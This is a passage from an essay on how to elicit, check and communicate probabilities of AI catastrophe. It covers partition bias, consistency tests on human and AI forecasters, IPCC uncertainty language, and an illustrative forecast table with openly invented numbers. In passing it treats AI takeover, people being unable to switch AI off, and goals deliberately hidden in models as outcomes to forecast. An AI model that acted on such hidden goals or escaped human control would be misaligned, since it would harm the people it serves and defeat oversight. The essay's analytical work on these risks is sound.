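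The drawback of letting forecasters write their own lists of outcomes is that the lists won't match. Suppose one forecaster lists takeover, war and "anything else", while another lists takeover, pandemic and "anything else". Averaging their figures for "anything else" would be a mistake, because the second forecaster's figure includes war and the first's doesn't. Decision analysts have studied this problem in papers such as *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*. People may also drift toward giving every item on their own list the same probability, so a forecaster who thinks of five routes to doom and one to survival could end up more pessimistic for that reason alone.

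A compromise is to have one group propose the items and another judge them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its conditional trees project. The questions it collected were informative, but the work was slow.

### Checking the sums and correcting them

Researchers can also check whether a person's answers fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out a series of tests for AI models that work just as well for people. One of them uses a rule that holds for any two events A and B:

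P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

A survey should ask for the probability of doom as a whole and, somewhere else, for the probabilities of its parts, to check that the answers agree. If someone gives 10% for the whole and 4%, 5% and 4% for three non-overlapping parts that cover it, the parts add up to 13% and at least one answer has to change. Checking that the numbers on one list add up to 100% isn't enough, because they usually do even when the list has distorted them.

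When a total doesn't match the sum of its parts, the mismatch doesn't show which figure is more accurate, since asking about the parts can make a total either more or less accurate, as it did for Tversky and Koehler's students. Researchers can show people the conflict and let them revise their answers, as Karger and colleagues did by email, but this takes time, and some people will just lower the last number until the sum works.

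The remaining option is to estimate the pull toward equal shares and subtract it. In the mixing model, a forecaster who gave equal shares a weight of 0.3 put doom at 18.5% on a list of two outcomes and 8.5% on a list of six. A researcher who saw only those two answers could work backwards:

a = (18.5% − 8.5%) / (50% − 16.7%) = 0.3

considered belief = (18.5% − 0.3 × 50%) / 0.7 = 5%.

The method in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* relies on a related regularity. For two-category questions, the model adds the same amount, a/2, to every answer, so subtracting one answer from another removes it. If the forecaster's considered beliefs are 5% for "AI kills everyone" and 9% for "AI kills at least a tenth of humanity", the stated answers will be 18.5% and 21.3%. The difference between them is 2.8 points, which must still be divided by 0.7 to recover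 the 4-point difference between the considered beliefs. Clemen and Ulu report preliminary evidence that their method reduces partition dependence.

These corrections require no extra work from respondents, but they depend on the model being right. If someone puts doom at 1% when offered two outcomes, the formula above gives a considered belief of −20%. The weight of 0.3 is clearly wrong for that person, and a weight this large would also be wrong for the typical researcher in the AI Impacts survey, who answered 5%. Analysts should correct a group's answers only with a weight estimated from that group, and should publish the uncorrected answers too.

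### AI models as respondents

AI models can answer hundreds of versions of a question without fatigue or any memory of earlier versions. They are also very cheap. In *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), 3,360 calls to a commercial model cost less than eight cents, whereas Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's six steps cost $231,000. The models also forecast well on ordinary questions. In July 2026, one reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill.

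But AI models' answers also depend on the form of the question. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items that each had three possible labels, with exactly one correct. When they asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 114% on average instead of 100%. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse on a related check. It rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, judging by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word.

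Jev's probabilities for the three labels totalled 114% mostly because Jev was too ready to agree with statements about single labels. The human pull toward 50% on yes-or-no questions could explain the total, but not Jev's other answers. Jev gave each label 38% on average where coherence required 33.3%, which the mixing model would reproduce with a weight of 0.28. The same model predicts that Jev's answers to "is it *not* this label?" should fall from 66.7% to about 62%, but they averaged about 67%. People often give an event a higher probability when its parts are spelled out, but neither system did. A questionnaire that AI models answer consistently may therefore still mislead human respondents, and a correction designed for people may not suit AI models.

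*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models' overall probabilities match their own averages over scenarios. In one type of problem, a model saw a news source's past reporting record and judged a new claim. In separate conversations, it gave the probability that the claim was true, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability that the claim was true in each of two cases, a careful source and a careless one. By the law of total probability, the first answer should equal the average of the probabilities for the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is.

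The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average mismatches of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Other models had larger mismatches, and some erred in the same direction however Potash worded the question, so asking again and averaging wouldn't fix their answers. In all seven models, larger mismatches went with less accurate answers, which makes the mismatch a useful warning sign when nobody knows the true answer. But it doesn't show which number to keep. Among Gemini 3.8 Flash's most inconsistent answers, the average over scenarios was usually closer to the truth, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer tended to be better. Potash used only problems with true answers between 10% and 90%, so the results may not apply to a catastrophe with a probability of 2%.

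Asking a model for more detail can make its answers less accurate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, had models give several estimates in one answer, sometimes with a weight for each. On probability problems with a calculable answer, asking for the weights raised the average error by 2.75 points. This happened because the request changed the estimates themselves. Applying the weights to a given set of estimates, instead of averaging them equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

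The biggest gap is the models' record on conditional forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought the models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how they compared with the average smart person. A new benchmark is due within months. Until then, AIRO's forecasts of how risk changes with AI capabilities depend on a skill that models hadn't mastered when last tested, even if their unconditional forecasts are excellent.

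Alexander is more hopeful about causal questions, such as whether slowing AI down would make it safer. A forecaster could include every factor that might affect both speed and danger, such as an arms race, and then compare futures that differ only in speed. Ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI model. The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

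Small biases add up across so many branches. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Jev, whose probabilities have two decimal places, never gave 0 in 2.4 million answers. If a model that never goes below 1% were asked separately about 1,024 combinations, its probabilities would total at least 1,024%. Rescaling would bring the total back to 100%, but most of that total would still come from the 1% minimum.

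AI progress is also a hard subject for AI models to forecast. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters keep underestimating it. He cites their summer 2026 forecast of only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that models' forecasting ability varies greatly with what people ask and how. For now, AI models are best used to test a questionnaire before people see it. If ten wordings of a question about doom produce ten very different answers, researchers should find out why before paying experts to answer it.

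### Likelihood and confidence

Climate scientists have been reporting uncertain findings to governments for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has its authors use two separate scales. The likelihood scale gives fixed meanings to words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
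| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, and the rating depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. A fair coin and one with an unknown bias would get the same likelihood of heads but different levels of confidence.

AI forecasters could easily copy the confidence scale. The likelihood words are less suitable because they are too coarse in the range that matters for p(doom). A 12% chance of extinction would be "unlikely". The LEAP experts' 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and AIRO's 6% would both be "very unlikely", although the second is three times the first.

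Readers also misunderstand phrases such as "very unlikely". In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por published an experiment in which people read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the intended probabilities. Their answers were too close to 50%, even when they could look up the official meanings. Budescu and colleagues found the same tendency in a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Putting numbers next to the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought answers closer to the intended meanings. If readers treat AI risk in the same way, and a forecaster writes only that extinction is "very unlikely", they will think it more likely than the forecaster meant.

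Many experts worry that giving a range will make them look ignorant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments on this question, one of them on the BBC News website. People who saw a numerical range noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Vague statements that a figure was uncertain reduced trust more. These results are encouraging, but the experiments concerned present-day facts such as unemployment, with fairly narrow ranges. People may well react differently to a "5% to 26%" chance of extinction.

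The IPCC generally uses likelihood terms only for findings in which it has high confidence. An AI panel that followed this practice would probably publish no likelihood for extinction. That would avoid false precision, but the public would still hear numbers from podcasts and posts on X. Publishing an estimate labeled "low confidence" seems better than leaving the public with only those numbers.

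### Should scenarios have probabilities?

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for the world's greenhouse gas emissions and refused to say how likely any of them were. They belonged to four families, each with its own assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The panel's next major report projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100. Much of that spread came from the choice of scenario.

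The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that governments couldn't decide how much to spend on avoiding dangerous warming without knowing how likely it was. If the experts gave no probabilities, he argued, people who knew less would invent their own.

Many people would presumably treat the scenarios as equally likely, which would make their probabilities partition-dependent. Readers who counted the four families would give 25% to A1, the family with the fastest economic growth. But three of the six illustrative scenarios the panel highlighted belonged to A1, so readers who counted those would give it 50%.

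Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probability in the natural sciences is based on repeated measurement, while future emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. In their view, an expert's probability for a scenario would make a guess look scientific.

Their point about choices is strong. A government that reads "high emissions are 70% likely" may treat them as inevitable when it could prevent them. But Schneider was right that readers would assume probabilities if they weren't given any. Many later studies used RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as if it were the expected result of doing nothing, and in 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that this was misleading. The IPCC itself wrote in 2021 that recent changes in the energy sector made such high emissions unlikely.

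The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate choices from facts. Governments choose whether to sign a treaty, so a forecaster can give one set of probabilities with the treaty and another without it. How hard it is to control very capable AI is a fact, so a forecaster can give it a probability without predicting what governments will do.

The same decision now arises for AI scenario reports. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026) describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats all four as plausible without giving probabilities. This helps a government check whether its plans would work in very different futures, but is less helpful to one that can prepare properly for only two of them. A reader who gives each scenario a 25% chance will put the chance of a stall or slowdown at 50%, simply because those are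 two of the OECD's four scenarios.

A single detailed story can leave readers unsure how likely it is meant to be. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrival of superhuman AI month by month, with one ending in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. The introduction gives no odds for either ending. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence but that their median dates were somewhat later.

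The most likely year and the year by which the total probability passes 50% can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and the rest to later years or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. One sentence with such figures at the start of the story would have made the later note unnecessary.

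### A model report

Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" can be expanded into a fuller forecast. The example below uses an imaginary forecaster, and **all its numbers are invented for illustration**, not taken from Hubinger.

The event being forecast is that no human is alive at the end of September 9, 2036, mainly because of the actions of AI systems, whether or not anyone directed them. The forecast takes into account the safeguards people are likely to adopt.

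**The scenarios.** The most important factor for this forecaster is when AI takes over AI research, meaning that it can do the whole job without human help. The forecaster gives a 50% chance that this happens by the end of 2029 ("early"), 30% that it happens later but by the deadline ("late"), and 20% that it doesn't happen by the deadline ("never" in the table).

**The outcomes.** Each future belongs in the first row that fits it, so no future counts twice.

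| Outcome by the deadline | If early (50%) | If late (30%) | If never (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 20% | 6% | 1% | 12% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 6% | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| AI holds decisive power and people can't switch it off | 14% | 8% | 3% | 10% |
| Average world income at least doubles after inflation | 36% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Anything else | 24% | 50% | 80% | 43% |

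The top right figure comes from the law of total probability: 50% × 20% + 30% × 6% + 20% × 1% = 12%. The catch-all has the highest overall probability, which is probably appropriate for a forecast about ten very uncertain years.

Readers who define doom differently can each calculate their own probability. Under AIRO's definition, the probability of doom is 12% + 5% = 17%. Someone who also counts a loss of control gets 27%. The early scenario contributes 10 of the 12 percentage points for extinction. If that scenario is ruled out and the other two keep their relative weights, the risk of extinction is 60% × 6% + 40% × 1% = 4%. As with LEAP's scenarios, a policy that delayed the automation of AI research wouldn't necessarily lower the risk to 4%.

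The forecaster finds it hard to choose between 30% and 70% for the probability of the early scenario, and between 8% and 35% for the risk of extinction if it happens. With the risk outside that scenario fixed at 4%, the total risk ranges from about 5% (30% × 8% + 70% × 4% = 5.2%) to about 26% (70% × 35% + 30% × 4% = 25.7%). The original ">10%" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 80%.

The report should state that confidence in the probability is low, because there are no past cases and well-informed people disagree. Gold complains that the public takes such a number to be an expert estimate, so the report should also describe the number as one person's judgement.

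**What would change the forecast.** The forecaster gives a 40% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system carries out a major AI research project without human help. If that happens, the forecast rises from 12% to 18%. If it doesn't, the forecast has to fall to 8%, since 40% × 18% + 60% × 8% = 12%. The forecaster also gives a 25% chance that by then researchers can reliably find goals that other researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. If they can, the 12% forecast would fall to 6%; if they can't, it would rise to 14%. In 2028, anyone can check whether the forecaster updated the forecast as stated.

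The table can still pull forecasts toward equal shares, which are 20% each because it has five rows. If the forecaster's considered belief in extinction in the "never" scenario is 1% and equal shares have a weight of 0.25, the stated figure will be 5.75%. Before publishing, the forecaster should estimate the chance of extinction directly, without the table, and then fill in the table again with the last two rows merged. If the answers differ, the report should include them all.

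### Will anyone read the table?

A journalist on deadline will take one number, probably the most frightening one. The coverage of Hubinger's post shows some of what gets lost. Maxwell's headline in SFist, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and Chen's headline in Auton AI News compare with the original as follows.

| | Who | Probability | Deadline |
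|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Maxwell | Anthropic researcher | 10% | Within 10 years |
| CBS News | Anthropic researcher | More than 10% | None |
| Chen | Jacob Coxon | 10% | By 2030 |

All three kept the 10% and the idea that everyone dies, but each left out at least one of the person making the estimate, the "more than" and the deadline. Hubinger's post was only a few lines long, so its length doesn't explain the omissions. A table with 15 conditional probabilities is unlikely to be reported more completely.

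Reports can also omit which event a probability refers to. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. That study's definition of a catastrophe includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion. If a headline put its 10% beside Hubinger's, readers could not tell that Hubinger's number refers to the end of humanity, while the study's could refer to a cyberattack that causes a loss of that size.

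So forecasters should put everything essential in the one sentence that people will copy. The imaginary forecaster might write: "I think there is a 12% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036: 20% if AI takes over AI research by 2030, and 4% if it doesn't." This gives the event, the deadline and the main source of the risk, and is short enough for a post on X. Someone may still quote only the 20%, but cutting a sentence in half is more obviously misleading than leaving out a table, and other readers can point to the missing half.

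The table is for the few people who need to do something with the forecast. An official deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs to know which scenarios it would help in, and another forecaster who gets 1% needs to find out where they disagree. Neither can learn this from the headline. The extra detail takes work. This forecaster had to provide three scenario weights, 15 conditional probabilities and several more numbers for the range and the tests, and if someone makes those up in five minutes, the result is still a guess, even if it looks more impressive. The one sentence is enough for a passing remark on a podcast, but a forecast that a government is going to cite should have the whole report behind it.
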